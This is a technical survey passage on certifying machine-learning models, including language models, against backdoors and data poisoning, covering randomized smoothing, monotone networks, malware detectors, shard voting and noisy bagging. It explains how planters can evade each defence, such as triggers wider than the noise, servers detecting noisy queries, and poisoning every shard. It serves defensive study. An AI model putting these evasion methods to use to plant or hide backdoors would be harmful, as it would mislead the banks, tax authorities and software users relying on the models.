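| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 4 |
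| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | – |

Increasing the number of runs from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the ceiling by only a fifth. An attacker can also force abstentions by moving an input to where the vote is nearly tied, even inside the certified radius. A bank should therefore send abstentions to a human reviewer and never treat them as approvals.

The bank needs fewer runs if it uses an approximate average. About 1,500 runs are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 99.9% probability, by the inequality that Goldwasser and colleagues use, regardless of how many entries the input has. Estimating it to within 0.01 with the same probability takes about 150,000 runs.

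Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical. An attacker who can resubmit the same input many times could eventually benefit from such an error. But when the vote is unanimous, reducing the chance from one in a thousand to one in a million takes only twice as many runs of the model to certify the same radius.

Computing time is a bigger obstacle. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph, but only 0.15 seconds to predict its class from 100 runs without certifying it. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify 50,000 ImageNet photographs at over 1,500 GPU-hours.

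Several recent methods run the model fewer times but give a weaker guarantee. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote and calibrates its predictions on sample inputs. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) reduces the runs per input from 2,000 to 51 but bounds only the average rate of error. This is a poor trade for a defender against triggers, because inputs with a trigger are so rare in ordinary data that a method could be wrong on all of them and still have a low average error.

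*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces the noisy runs with a calculation that treats most of the network as linear near the input. This cuts the time per ImageNet photograph from about 124 seconds to 11. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the paper reports 85.4% accuracy for a kind of network that gets only 8.4% right when the noise is added and the votes are counted, so the calculation can't match the actual vote. It is especially unsafe for an untrusted model, because someone planting a trigger can make the model's output look flat at an input but jump a short distance away.

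### Making a finished model tolerate noise

The certificate is valid for any model, but it is useful only if the model still recognizes noisy inputs. Lin and colleagues applied smoothing with noise of σ = 0.5 to networks trained only on clean images. Accuracy was 8.4% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet, compared with 63.4% and 56.5% for networks trained on noisy images. The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. Its typical length, σ√d, is about 28 for a CIFAR-10 image and 194 for a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet image, while the certified radii are around 1.

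Someone who has received a finished model can put a denoiser in front of it. A common choice is a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise and normally used to generate images. It estimates the noise in each noisy copy in a single pass and subtracts it, so the classifier receives a nearly clean image. The certificate still holds because it applies to any function, including the denoiser and classifier combined, even if the denoiser also comes from an untrusted source.

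The denoiser makes mistakes, however, and they grow with σ. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers further on denoised images so that the classifiers would tolerate these mistakes. In one version, they searched for noise that the denoiser and classifier together handled badly. The table shows their ImageNet results with 10,000 runs per image. Clean accuracies are for the smoothed models, and the certificates at radius 2 need the larger σ.

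| Classifier behind the denoiser | Clean, σ = 0.5 (%) | Certified at 0.5 (%) | Certified at 1 (%) | Clean, σ = 1 (%) | Certified at 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 73 | 62 | 54 | 59 | 30 |
| Trained further with random noise | 76 | 68 | 59 | 67 | 39 |
| Trained further with hard noise | 79 | 74 | 64 | 68 | 40 |

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49%, 37% and 19% at the same three radii. The new figures come from only 100 test images, so differences of a few points mean little. But smoothing beats Lipschitz networks on ImageNet by far more than that. At radius 1, even the unmodified classifier certifies 54%, compared with 22.4% for the largest LipNeXt network.

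On CIFAR-10, Lipschitz networks do better than smoothed classifiers at small radii. The best smoothed classifier that Hedayatnia and colleagues trained certifies 69.6% of images at radius 0.25 and has a clean accuracy of 75.2%. The largest LipNeXt, which was also trained on generated images, certifies almost as many at a slightly larger radius and has a clean accuracy of 92.7%.

A developer who controls the training does not need the denoiser. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) describes a model trained to give consistent answers under noise. It certifies more ImageNet images than methods with a denoiser and takes 53 seconds per image. A bank that receives a finished model cannot use this approach unless it trains a replacement. Adding noise to the training data is a different technique, meant to defend against poisoning.

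### Choosing σ

The choice of σ starts with the largest change r that must never switch the answer. If a typical vote share is p_A, the certificate reaches r when

σ = r/Φ⁻¹(p_A).

For r = 1, this gives σ = 0.43 if 99% of the copies agree and 0.78 if 90% do. With 10,000 runs, a σ below 0.31 cannot certify that radius, even if all the copies agree. Since p_A depends on σ, the user has to try several values of σ on trusted test data and compare clean accuracy, certified accuracy at r, and abstentions.

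Too large a σ lowers accuracy on clean inputs because the noise hides features the model uses. For Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet networks, clean accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1. The best σ was 0.25 for certifying a radius of 0.5, and 0.5 for a radius of 1. If a model is not accurate enough at the σ needed to certify a radius r, smoothing cannot rule out triggers of size r for that model.

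The units also matter, because noise of width 1,000 is reasonable for an amount in dollars but far too large for an age in years. The user must therefore rescale the inputs first, and the scaling also determines what the certified distance means. Gaussian noise makes no sense for a name or an address. For binary inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues note that similar theorems hold if the noise flips entries at random and distance is the number of flipped entries. A trigger in a field that gets no noise appears unchanged in every noisy copy.

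### Triggers larger than the noise

A planter who knows σ can still evade smoothing with a larger trigger. If the loan model approves every request between $60,000 and $70,000, noise of $1,000 almost never moves a request for $65,000 out of that range. The model therefore approves nearly every noisy copy, and the certificate for that answer is valid. Testing would probably expose a range this wide in a single input, but the planter could make the trigger rarer by requiring several inputs to meet conditions at once.

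Keeping the noise level σ secret helps only a little, because whoever plants the backdoor can estimate the largest σ at which the model is still useful and design a trigger that works at that level. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that, in the extreme case, the noise needed to neutralize the backdoor would also make the model useless on clean inputs.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) goes further and concludes that smoothing is not an effective defence against malicious backdoors. In its example, a tax authority buys a model that flags fraudulent returns, and the seller has secretly exempted certain people. The seller can make the model wrong on every input near an exempted person's return, so the model gives the same wrong answer on all the noisy copies. This is consistent with the slope bound, which rules out small changes that switch an answer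 but allows a model to be wrong across a whole neighbourhood.

Their alternative is to query the model at random points far from the input and combine the answers. For example, to add x and y with a program that is wrong on some inputs, a user can pick a random u, compute x + u and y − u, and add the results. Each query looks like a random input that the planter could not have targeted. But this works only if the true function has a known structure, such as being close to linear or close to a polynomial.

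A certificate can also help an attacker. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that an attacker can use a published radius to skip changes too small to alter the model's answer, and they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

Smoothing gives even less protection if the planter runs the model on their server. The proofs assume that the same function answers every query, but the server could detect a series of noisy copies and average them. Averaging 10,000 copies recovers each entry of the original input to within about σ/100, which may be enough to reveal the trigger and let the server change its replies. The bank therefore needs its own copy of the model, or some other assurance that the replies to its queries do not depend on one another.

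## Requiring outputs to rise or fall in one direction

Lipschitz bounds and smoothing both fail against a large enough trigger. Monotonicity doesn't have this weakness, because it restricts the direction of a change regardless of its size.

If a loan score never rises as the requested amount increases, the model has a single cut-off for each customer, approving requests below it and refusing those above it. A pattern of digits in the amount therefore cannot work as a trigger. The constraint also exposes a backdoor that approves every request between $60,000 and $70,000, which smoothing misses. If the model approves a customer's request for $65,000, it must also approve every smaller request from that customer, and ordinary tests with smaller amounts would show this.

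### Building a monotone network

The simplest method is to allow no negative weights. If a layer has no negative weights and its activation function never decreases, as with ReLU, then raising the layer's input cannot lower its output. A chain of such layers is therefore monotone. During training, the software resets any negative weight to zero. If an input should lower the score, such as the requested amount, the designer reverses its sign before it enters the network.

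The model also needs to output a single score. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, point out that the rule achieves nothing in a network that computes one score per class and converts the scores to probabilities with softmax, because an attacker can lower the probability of one class by raising the score of another.

Non-negative weights also limit what a network can learn. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) note in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* that a ReLU network with only non-negative weights is always convex, so its slope can never decrease as an input grows. Such a network can't represent a score that rises quickly with income up to $50,000 and then levels off.

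Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, avoid this problem by starting from a Lipschitz network. They build a network g whose output changes by at most λ times the sum of the absolute changes to its inputs (the ℓ1 norm). The slope of g in each input then lies between −λ and λ. They add λ times every input that should be monotone:

f(x) = g(x) + λ · Σ xᵢ.

This raises the slopes in those inputs to between 0 and 2λ, so f never falls when one of them increases. f can still rise or fall with the other inputs. The ℓ1 norm is essential because an ℓ2 bound would limit the slopes jointly. For f to be flat in two monotone inputs at once, g needs a slope of −λ in both. That gradient has length √2 · λ, which an ℓ2 bound of λ forbids.

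With an activation function that sorts entries, the design can approximate any monotone function whose slopes stay within the limit. An experiment at the Large Hadron Collider uses it to decide in real time which particle collisions to keep. A bank that used it would limit both the direction and the steepness of changes in the score.

Liu and colleagues train an ordinary ReLU network with a penalty on slopes of the wrong sign, measured at 1,024 random inputs in each training step. An optimization program then searches for the lowest slope over the permitted range of inputs. The network is monotone if that slope is zero or more; otherwise, they increase the penalty and train again. The search can be slow, since checking a ReLU network for monotonicity is co-NP-complete, as Wurm (2026) discusses in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*.

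Plotting the score against one input at a time is not enough to check that a network is monotone. Liu and colleagues trained a network on data about reoffending, using a penalty meant to make the score monotone in four inputs. For one person in the data, all four plots looked right, but lowering several of the inputs together raised the score.

### Malware detectors

Most of the evidence on monotone models under attack comes from malware detection, where an attacker can easily add harmless-looking code to a malicious program but may break the program by removing code. Similarly, Fleshman and colleagues got every spam message in one collection past an ordinary filter by appending 7 words typical of legitimate mail, and in another collection 4 words were enough.

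If a detector's score can only rise as a file gains content, adding content cannot hide a malicious file that the detector would otherwise catch. This rules out a backdoor that lets through any file containing a secret string, however long, because adding the string would have to lower the score.

The guarantee depends on choosing features that an attacker can change in only one direction. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018), Incer, Theodorides and colleagues kept all or part of 8 of the 13 feature categories in an existing Windows malware detector. They kept imported functions, because an attacker can easily add an import but not easily remove one that the program uses. They dropped network addresses, because an attacker can swap one for another. They coded a missing digital signature from a trusted company as 1, because they assumed that anyone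 can remove a signature but a malware author can't get one.

Microsoft reports that attackers have obtained trusted certificates by impersonating registered businesses, so the monotone models in its Defender antivirus software ignore signatures and all other signs that a file is harmless. Microsoft began using these models alongside its ordinary ones in late 2018, and reported that one of them protected about 200,000 devices a month from malware that nothing else caught.

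Incer and colleagues also tested a combination that flags a file if either a monotone or an ordinary classifier does. It detected 73% of malware, nearly as much as the ordinary classifier alone, with a false alarm rate of about 1%. The monotone classifier caught 56%, and an attacker limited to the easy changes could not hide any of these files. A backdoor in the ordinary classifier could hide only the other 17%.

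A newer design loses less accuracy by restricting less of the network. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) describes MalSets, a detector for Android apps. It converts each feature of an app, such as a permission, into a vector. It then takes the largest value in each coordinate across all the features and sums these maxima with non-negative weights. Adding a feature can raise a maximum but never lower it, so the network that produces the vectors needs no restriction.

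The researchers attacked MalSets by adding up to 100 code fragments from harmless apps to each malicious one. None of their five attack methods succeeded, but the strongest evaded the same design without the sign restriction in 96.5% of cases. In another test, the monthly retraining data also included attacked apps. The researchers measured the effect with the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. It fell from 48.1% to between 30% and 37% for the unrestricted version and stayed at 38.4% for MalSets.

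Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, prove that monotone features and a monotone classifier together guarantee robustness. They tested this approach with 40 hand-picked features that attackers without the source code should find hard to lower. The table compares ordinary and monotone models without an attack. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

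| Test | Measure | Ordinary (%) | Monotone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incer and colleagues, Windows programs | Detection at about 1% false alarms | 74.6 | 61.9 |
| Fleshman and colleagues, Windows programs | Accuracy | 94.1 | 89.4 |
| Fleshman and colleagues, 2006 spam | Accuracy | 96.5 | 82.6 |
| Fleshman and colleagues, 2007 spam | Accuracy | 99.7 | 93.6 |
| Gimenez and colleagues, 40 features | AUC | 89.9 | 69.0 |
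| Herzog and colleagues, Android apps | F1 | 48.1 | 38.4 |

The data and measures differ too much to rank the methods, but monotonicity lowered performance in every test. In a monotone detector, no feature can count as evidence that a file is harmless. If a harmless app contains all the features of a malicious one, the detector must give it at least as high a score. Herzog and colleagues found this problem for 32% of malware when the detector used only a fixed list of 10,000 features, but for 3% when it used every feature.

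A monotone classifier gives no guarantee if its features can fall when an attacker adds content. A common feature set for Windows programs includes the share of each byte value in the file's text, and adding text made of other bytes lowers that share. On this feature set, Gimenez and colleagues' monotone network resisted all their attacks on only 71.5% of malware samples, compared with 82% for an ordinary network. They then added a first layer, trained on example attacks, that combines the features into ones that attacks don't lower. This raised the figure to 96%, but the guarantee covers only the kinds of change in the training examples.

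### Triggers that consist of removing something

An attacker can also remove content from the file. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) measured how well monotone classifiers withstand this. A PDF's contents form a tree, with up to 42 branches below the root in the paper's data. For about 3,400 malicious files, the paper calculated what share a classifier would still catch after any possible insertion, or after any deletion within one or two branches.

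| Classifier | Any insertion (%) | Deletion in one branch (%) | Deletion in two branches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0 | 90.3 | 49.8 |
| Monotone decision trees | 98.9–99.1 | 5.7–8.8 | 0 |
| Network trained against insertions and deletions | 89.0 | 99.0 | 58.6 |

The monotone classifiers did far worse than the ordinary network against deletions. They rely entirely on signs of malice, so each deletion can remove evidence, and nothing else in the file can make up for it. Real attackers have fewer options than the calculation allows, because it includes deletions that would stop the malware from working.

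Someone planting a trigger can exploit this weakness. Suppose a detector flags a malicious file only if the file also imports a very common library. This rule is monotone and catches nearly all malware in a test set, but leaving the library out acts as a trigger that lets a malicious file pass.

Poisoning can have a similar effect. Herzog and colleagues warn that monotonicity does not prevent it, and that an attacker could add malicious features to harmless training files. A detector trained on those files may stop treating the features as evidence of malware. Malware with no other suspicious features would then evade detection without a trigger.

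### Other triggers that remain possible

In the loan model, the constraint applies only to the requested amount. Let z stand for the rest of the application. The model can approve a loan whenever the amount is at most t(z), where t can be any function. A planter can set t to $1 million for every customer whose address contains a certain misspelling, and the score still never rises as the amount increases.

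The planter can also make the score change as sharply as they like in the permitted direction. A model may approve a request for $50,000 and refuse one for $50,001, both with great confidence. Each customer has only one cut-off amount, but a planter who wants certain people refused can set it just below what they are likely to request. In a malware detector, an added string may raise a harmless program's score from very low to very high, so someone could plant this kind of trigger to block a competitor's software.

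Constraining more inputs doesn't always help, because a trigger can change two of them at once. Suppose the score must never rise with the requested amount and never fall with income. The model can still approve a customer who reports an income of $50,017 and requests $50,017, but reject the same customer if both figures are $50,016 or both are $50,018. Increasing the income can't lower the score and increasing the amount can't raise it, so when both increase, the constraints allow the score to move either way.

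### Inputs that monotonicity does not connect

The income example is a case of a general limit. Write x ≤ y if no entry of x is larger than the corresponding entry of y. Two inputs are incomparable if neither x ≤ y nor y ≤ x holds. Let A be a finite set of inputs of which every two are incomparable, and let g assign any scores between 0 and 1 to the members of A. For every input x, define

f(x) = the largest g(a) among the members a of A with a ≤ x,

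and f(x) = 0 if there are none. This function is monotone: if x ≤ y, every member of A that lies below x also lies below y, so the maximum for y covers at least as many values. It also agrees with g on all of A, because the only member of A that lies below a is a itself. A monotone function can therefore take any values whatever on a set of incomparable inputs. (Lipschitz functions have a similar extension property for inputs that are far enough apart.)

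This means that requiring monotonicity may not restrict functions of text at all. Language models commonly represent each token by a list with one entry per word in the vocabulary, where the token's own entry is 1 and the others are 0. If two texts of the same length differ at some position, each has a 1 there where the other has a 0, so they are incomparable. Every function of such texts, with or without a backdoor, therefore matches some monotone function of these entries. Padding shorter texts with a special token doesn't change this, because replacing the padding with a word also turns a 1 into a 0.

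Fleshman and colleagues encountered this problem with MalConv, a network that reads a program's raw bytes and pads short files with a special value. Even with non-negative weights, attackers could hide 0.6% of malicious files by adding content, because padding slightly raised the network's malice score and the added content replaced some of it. The researchers suggest representing padding with all zeros. *Mal2GCN* (2021) traces the failure to the layer that converts bytes to vectors, which prevents MalConv from being monotone even if all its weights are non-negative.

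The loan amount can lose its protection in the same way. Suppose the model receives the amount as binary digits, and the score must never rise when a digit changes from 0 to 1. Going from $50,000 to $50,017 turns on the digits worth 32 and 1 but turns off the digit worth 16. Because some digits turn on and another turns off, the constraint doesn't determine which amount must score higher, and the model can approve $50,017 and refuse $50,000. To prevent this, the bank has to apply the constraint to the amount as a single number.

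If the data include the opposite of every binary digit as well as the digit itself, no two different inputs are comparable, so requiring monotonicity does not restrict the model's outputs on them. A planter can exploit this without a much larger model. Any logic circuit can be rewritten to negate only its inputs, with at most about twice as many gates. Because the data already contain the negated inputs, the rest of the circuit is monotone.

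This makes some monotone models as hard to learn from examples as arbitrary ones. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains that no efficient algorithm can learn all circuits of moderate size if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and much of cryptography depends on them. The result holds even if the algorithm can choose which inputs to test. It also applies to monotone circuits that receive every digit with its opposite, so knowing that such a model is monotone doesn't help a tester. *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026) bases hardness results for monotone circuits on the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve.

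When the inputs don't include the opposite digits, monotonicity does restrict a planter. *New Distinguishers for Negation-Limited Weak Pseudorandom Functions* (2022) shows how to tell monotone functions of n digits from random ones using only their values on random inputs. The method's running time grows much more slowly than 2ⁿ, with an exponent of roughly n^(1/3).

But monotonicity still allows many possible backdoors. Two different strings with the same number of ones are incomparable, so a monotone function can take any values on the 100-digit strings with exactly 50 ones. There are about 10²⁹ of these, or 8% of all 100-digit strings, and the share shrinks in proportion to 1/√m as the string length m grows. *Learning circuits with few negations* (2014) proves that learning monotone functions to within an error of a small constant divided by √m can take exponentially many queries. A tester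 could therefore predict a monotone model's answers for 95% of inputs and still miss a backdoor that affects only some of the strings with equal numbers of ones and zeros.

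## Certifying a training process against poisoned data

Lipschitz bounds, smoothing and monotonicity each still allow some kinds of backdoor in a finished model. If an attacker can only alter training data, a defender who runs the training can also limit how much those alterations can change the model's answers. The size and form of the trigger then matter less, and with some methods not at all.

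### Training and prediction as a single function

Training turns a dataset D into a model, and the model turns an input x into an answer. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, treat both steps as one function f(D, x), the answer that a model trained on D gives to x. Changing pixels in a training image, relabelling the image and adding a trigger to x all change the input of f. Randomized smoothing works on any function, including this one. The defender makes many noisy copies of the dataset, trains a model on each, and takes the majority answer.

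The resulting certificate proves that training on any dataset within a stated distance of the defender's own would have given the same answer to x. If the planter's alterations are within that distance, the original dataset is one of these, so the defender can conclude, without seeing it, that the poison did not change the answer.

If such a certificate holds x fixed, it doesn't show that a model trained on clean data would ignore the trigger. Suppose the bank's model approves a request for $30,137, and the approval is certified against ten altered training examples. Ten altered examples cannot have caused the approval, but the model may have learned to favour that amount from clean data.

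The defender has to run the scheme, because a dishonest trainer could ignore it. If the defender downloads a model and trains noisy copies of it further, the certificate covers only the additional data, because any backdoor in the downloaded weights is in every copy.

### Noise on all the training data

Wang and colleagues tested their method on images of handwritten 1s and 7s, with every pixel either black or white. They trained 10,000 small networks on noisy copies of the same 100 images, in which each pixel and label had a 10% chance of changing. They added the same kind of noise to the test images. For 36% of the test images, the majority answer was correct and certified to stay the same after any two changes to the training pixels, the training labels or the test image's pixels.

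That is two changes among about 79,000 entries. Even a simple backdoor attack might make three changes, by adding a one-pixel trigger to one training image, relabeling that image, and adding the same pixel to the test image. On a two-class task, a program that always answered "1" would be immune to poisoning and still be right about half the time.

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, use Gaussian noise. They treat the whole training set as one long vector, so the certificate for a majority vote under Gaussian noise applies to the total length of the planter's changes. If the planter adds a pattern of ℓ2 norm ε to each of r training images, the total length is ε√r. If the defender also adds noise to the test input, the certificate can cover a trigger of the same norm there, and the length becomes ε√(r + 1). The answer cannot change as long as

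ε√(r + 1) < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 1 and vote shares of 99% and 1%, the right-hand side is 2.33. For ε = 1, r + 1 can be at most 5, so the certificate covers four poisoned images and the trigger. A white 4 by 4 square on a black background has norm 4, so even one training image with that trigger exceeds the limit. Covering 100 poisoned images with ε = 1 would require σ = 4.3, more than four times the difference between a black and a white pixel.

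Weber and colleagues add no noise to the labels, so their certificate does not cover relabelling. They compare the poisoned dataset with one that has the original images but keeps the attacker's labels. The wrong labels can still lower accuracy, but the model does not learn to respond to the added pattern from images that don't contain it.

A model trained on noisy images does badly on clean ones, so Weber and colleagues also add noise to the test image. They generate this noise from a hash (a short fingerprint) of each trained model's file. The noise is therefore a fixed part of the model, and the certificate for the training data needs no correction. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, adding noise to the test images raised certified accuracy at small radii from about 20% to about 80%.

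In their main experiments the triggers had norm 0.1, which for a single grey pixel is a change of about 26 of its 255 steps. The researchers further trained 1,000 copies of pretrained networks on noisy data, or 200 for ImageNette. The ranges in the table cover three triggers: one pixel, four pixels, and a faint pattern over the whole image. MNIST is a standard set of handwritten digits. The last two columns include only test images on which the attack had succeeded against an ordinary network.

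| Data | Clean accuracy, ordinary (%) | Clean accuracy, RAB (%) | Correct under attack, RAB (%) | Correct with a certificate, RAB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.7–92.9 | 92.6 | 39.6–41.2 | 23.1–24.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.4–60.5 | 56.7–56.8 | 42.8–42.9 | 24.1–24.5 |
| ImageNette | 93.0–94.8 | 91.5–91.8 | 29.9–38.6 | 9.2–15.9 |

Clean accuracy falls only slightly, but even though the triggers are small, at most a quarter of the attacked images were classified correctly with a certificate.

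Using a simple nearest-neighbour classifier avoids the need to train so many models. It gives an input the most common label among the training examples most similar to it, and Weber and colleagues show how to calculate exactly how Gaussian noise affects this vote. Their method certified 33% to 42% of attacked messages in a spam dataset, but under 2% of attacked images.

### Votes among models trained on separate shards

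Adding noise to every example is wasteful if the planter has altered only a few. A defender can instead divide the data into separate parts, called shards, train one model on each, and let the models vote. Each example is in only one shard, so altering it can change at most one vote. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, who credit the method to Levine and Feizi, state the rule. If the winning answer has V₁ votes and the runner-up V₂, then k altered examples cannot change the result as long as

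V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1.

The factor of 2 is needed because a vote that moves from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two. Suppose that, of 100 models, 70 vote for the winner, 20 for the runner-up and 10 for other answers. The gap is 50, and altering 24 examples can reduce it to no less than 2, so the certificate covers k = 24. Altering 25 could produce a tie.

The proof assumes that altering a single example in a shard gives the planter complete control over the vote of the model trained on that shard. The certificate therefore covers any kind of alteration, including changed labels. It holds with certainty, not just with high probability, even if the planter knows which examples go into which shard.

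However, each model must depend only on its own shard, so the developer can't choose the training settings by looking at all the data. If inserting one example pushed all the later ones into different shards, a single alteration could also affect every vote. A developer can avoid this by choosing each example's shard from a hash of its content. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) points out that replacing an example can then change two votes, because the replacement may land in a different shard. In the 70-to-20 vote, the certificate would cover only 12 replacements.

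Even when all the models agree, k stays below half the number of shards. Using more shards raises this limit but gives each model less training data.

Shard voting holds the input x fixed. To cover a trigger in x too, the defender can add noise to x before the models vote. Suppose the planter reaches r of N shards, and the trigger alone could shift any answer's vote share by at most t. Rose and Oprea, following work by Saxena and colleagues, show that the total shift is at most

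r/N + (1 − r/N) · t.

If the planter reaches 10 of 100 shards and the trigger has norm 0.5 under noise of σ = 1, then t is 0.20 and the total is 0.28. The winner could lose that share and the runner-up could gain it, so the winner needs a lead of about 56 percentage points.

### Random subsamples with noise

Instead of using fixed shards, a defender can train each model on a random sample of the data, called a bag. Suppose the planter has altered 600 of 60,000 images, and each bag contains 100 images drawn at random. On average a bag contains one altered image, and 37% of bags contain none. Without noise, the certificate has to treat every bag with an altered image as lost. Their share is

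1 − (1 − 600/60,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

The winner would need a lead of more than twice this share, which is impossible.

Noise without subsampling also fails. If 600 images are each altered by a perturbation of norm 1, the combined perturbation has norm √600 ≈ 24.5, and certifying against it would require σ above 10 even with a 99% vote. In a bag with one altered image, the norm is only 1.

Rose and Oprea combine subsampling and noise. They calculate the certificate using f-divergences, a family of measures of how much two probability distributions differ. Each one averages a convex function f of the ratio between the two distributions' probabilities. The total variation distance, which gave the slope bound for smoothing, is one of these measures.

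Their proof pairs each bag from the original data with the bag that contains the same numbered images from the altered data. The divergence between the two overall distributions is at most the average divergence over all the pairs. There are 60,000¹⁰⁰ possible bags, but the bound for a pair depends only on s, the number of altered images in the bag, so the average has just 101 terms. For the total variation distance it is

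τ = Σ P(s) · [2Φ(ε√s / 2σ) − 1],

where P(s) is the probability that a bag contains s altered images. With ε = 1 and σ = 1, τ is 0.29 in this example. The winner needs a lead of 2τ, or 58 percentage points, so a vote of 79% to 21% gets a certificate against all 600 altered images.

If the certificate must also cover a trigger of norm 1 in the test input, √(s + 1) replaces √s. This raises τ to just over 0.5, which is too high even for a unanimous vote, but doubling σ lowers τ to 0.27. In their experiments, Rose and Oprea use hockey-stick divergences, another set of f-divergences, which can give larger certified radii than total variation from the same votes.

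The table compares the methods for 60,000 images, a vote of 99% to 1%, and an unchanged test input. The row for shards assumes an altered image stays in its shard, and the last row uses the formula for τ.

| Method | Images per model | Altered images covered | Limit on each alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on all images, σ = 1 | 60,000 | 5 | norm 1 |
| 600 shards | 100 | 293 | none |
| Random bags | 100 | 402 | none |
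| Random bags with noise, σ = 1 | 100 | about 1,350 | norm 1 |

In practice, models trained on 100 images or on very noisy ones rarely agree this well, so the guarantee covers fewer altered images. Rose and Oprea tested their method on the 1s and 7s from MNIST, about 13,000 training images, with changes of norm 1 to each poisoned image and to the test image. RAB certified essentially nothing once the poisoned share passed 0.5%. With 2% poisoned, or 260 images, bags with noise still had a certified accuracy of over 45%, though always answering "1" would again be right about half the time.

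The benefit of limiting the size of each alteration also disappears quickly as the limit rises. On all ten MNIST digits, with bags of 100, σ = 0.5 and unchanged test images, the certificates covered substantially more poisoned images when each alteration had norm at most 1 than when its size was unlimited, but at norm 2 there was almost no difference. An alteration of norm 2 is four times σ, so the term in square brackets is already 0.95 for a bag with one altered image, and the proof treats that bag as almost lost. Rose and Oprea prefer subsampling alone against large alterations, because enough noise to hide them would make the images unrecognizable.

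Adding noise to the labels improved on plain bagging only on two-class tasks. An image can remain recognizable when noise changes many of its pixels, but it has only one label. With strong noise on both the images and the labels, certificates for the 1s and 7s covered poisoning of up to 3.5% of the training set.

Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 networks for each MNIST experiment and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 experiment. Small bags limit the computation needed for training. For MNIST, 10,000 bags of 100 images contain a million images, about 17 times as many as the full training set. The defender can reuse the networks for every input, but has to run all of them on each one. The defender must draw the bags after the planter has altered the data, because a planter who knew the draws in advance could alter the images that appear in the most bags.

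### Certificates for language models

Ghitu and Wicker extend shard voting to models that write text. These models produce one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so the shard models vote on each token in turn. A token's certificate holds only if poisoning has not changed the earlier text, so the certificate for a passage is only as strong as the weakest certificate among its tokens. The shard models can also vote on whole phrases, which takes fewer rounds, but then slightly different wordings count as different answers.

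The researchers distinguish two guarantees. Stability means that poisoning cannot change the output at all, and validity means that it cannot produce a particular harmful output. Forcing a particular output is usually harder for a planter than just changing the output. Suppose 20 models vote 12 for token A, 7 for token B and 1 for a harmful token. Switching three votes from A to B changes the output, but the harmful token needs six votes from A to tie with B and seven to win outright. Ghitu and Wicker's method, Targeted Partition Aggregation, calculates how many votes the planter would have to change to make the harmful token win.

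They first applied it to a model that decides which software tool to call. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 shards and trained a copy of a 1-billion-weight model on each. For the median test request, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the ensemble produce a different valid tool call. The ensemble chose the right tool for 67% of requests, compared with 40% for the model without further training. Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per request instead of 0.3. Training only the last three layers made running the ensemble about six times faster, but lowered the accuracy to 54% and the median number of examples to 163.

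A second experiment used preference data, which are pairs of answers with the better one labeled. It split the data into 20 shards, so it could certify stability against at most nine altered examples. The table gives the range of results across three models with 1 to 4 billion weights.

| Guarantee | 1 altered example | 5 altered examples | 9 altered examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token cannot change (% of prompts) | 86–95 | 45–70 | 10–46 |
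| Average number of tokens that cannot change | 5.8–6.3 | 1.3–2.1 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Planter cannot force the first harmful token (% of prompts) | 100 | 96–99 | 26–55 |
| Average length for which the planter cannot force the harmful answer (tokens) | 20–25 | 18–22 | 8–9 |

Ghitu and Wicker also report higher figures for groups of 100 prompts. With nine altered examples, the planter could force the first harmful token on at most 1% to 7% of the prompts at once. This limits how many prompts the same poison can affect together, but it does not protect any particular prompt, and a planter with a hidden trigger may need to affect only one.

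Shard voting also helped against real attacks far beyond the certified limits. With 10% of the preference data poisoned, the attack succeeded in up to 49% of cases against a single model but in under 6% against the 20-model ensemble. The certificate assumes that one altered example is enough to control a model, but in practice an attack usually needs many more.

A certificate for a clean prompt does not apply to the same prompt with a trigger added, so the defender has to calculate one for each input that arrives. A unanimous vote is not evidence that the data are clean. If the planter has altered examples in all 500 shards, a prompt with the trigger could get a unanimous harmful answer. The certificate for that answer would be valid against up to 249 altered examples, but useless because the planter had altered at least 500.

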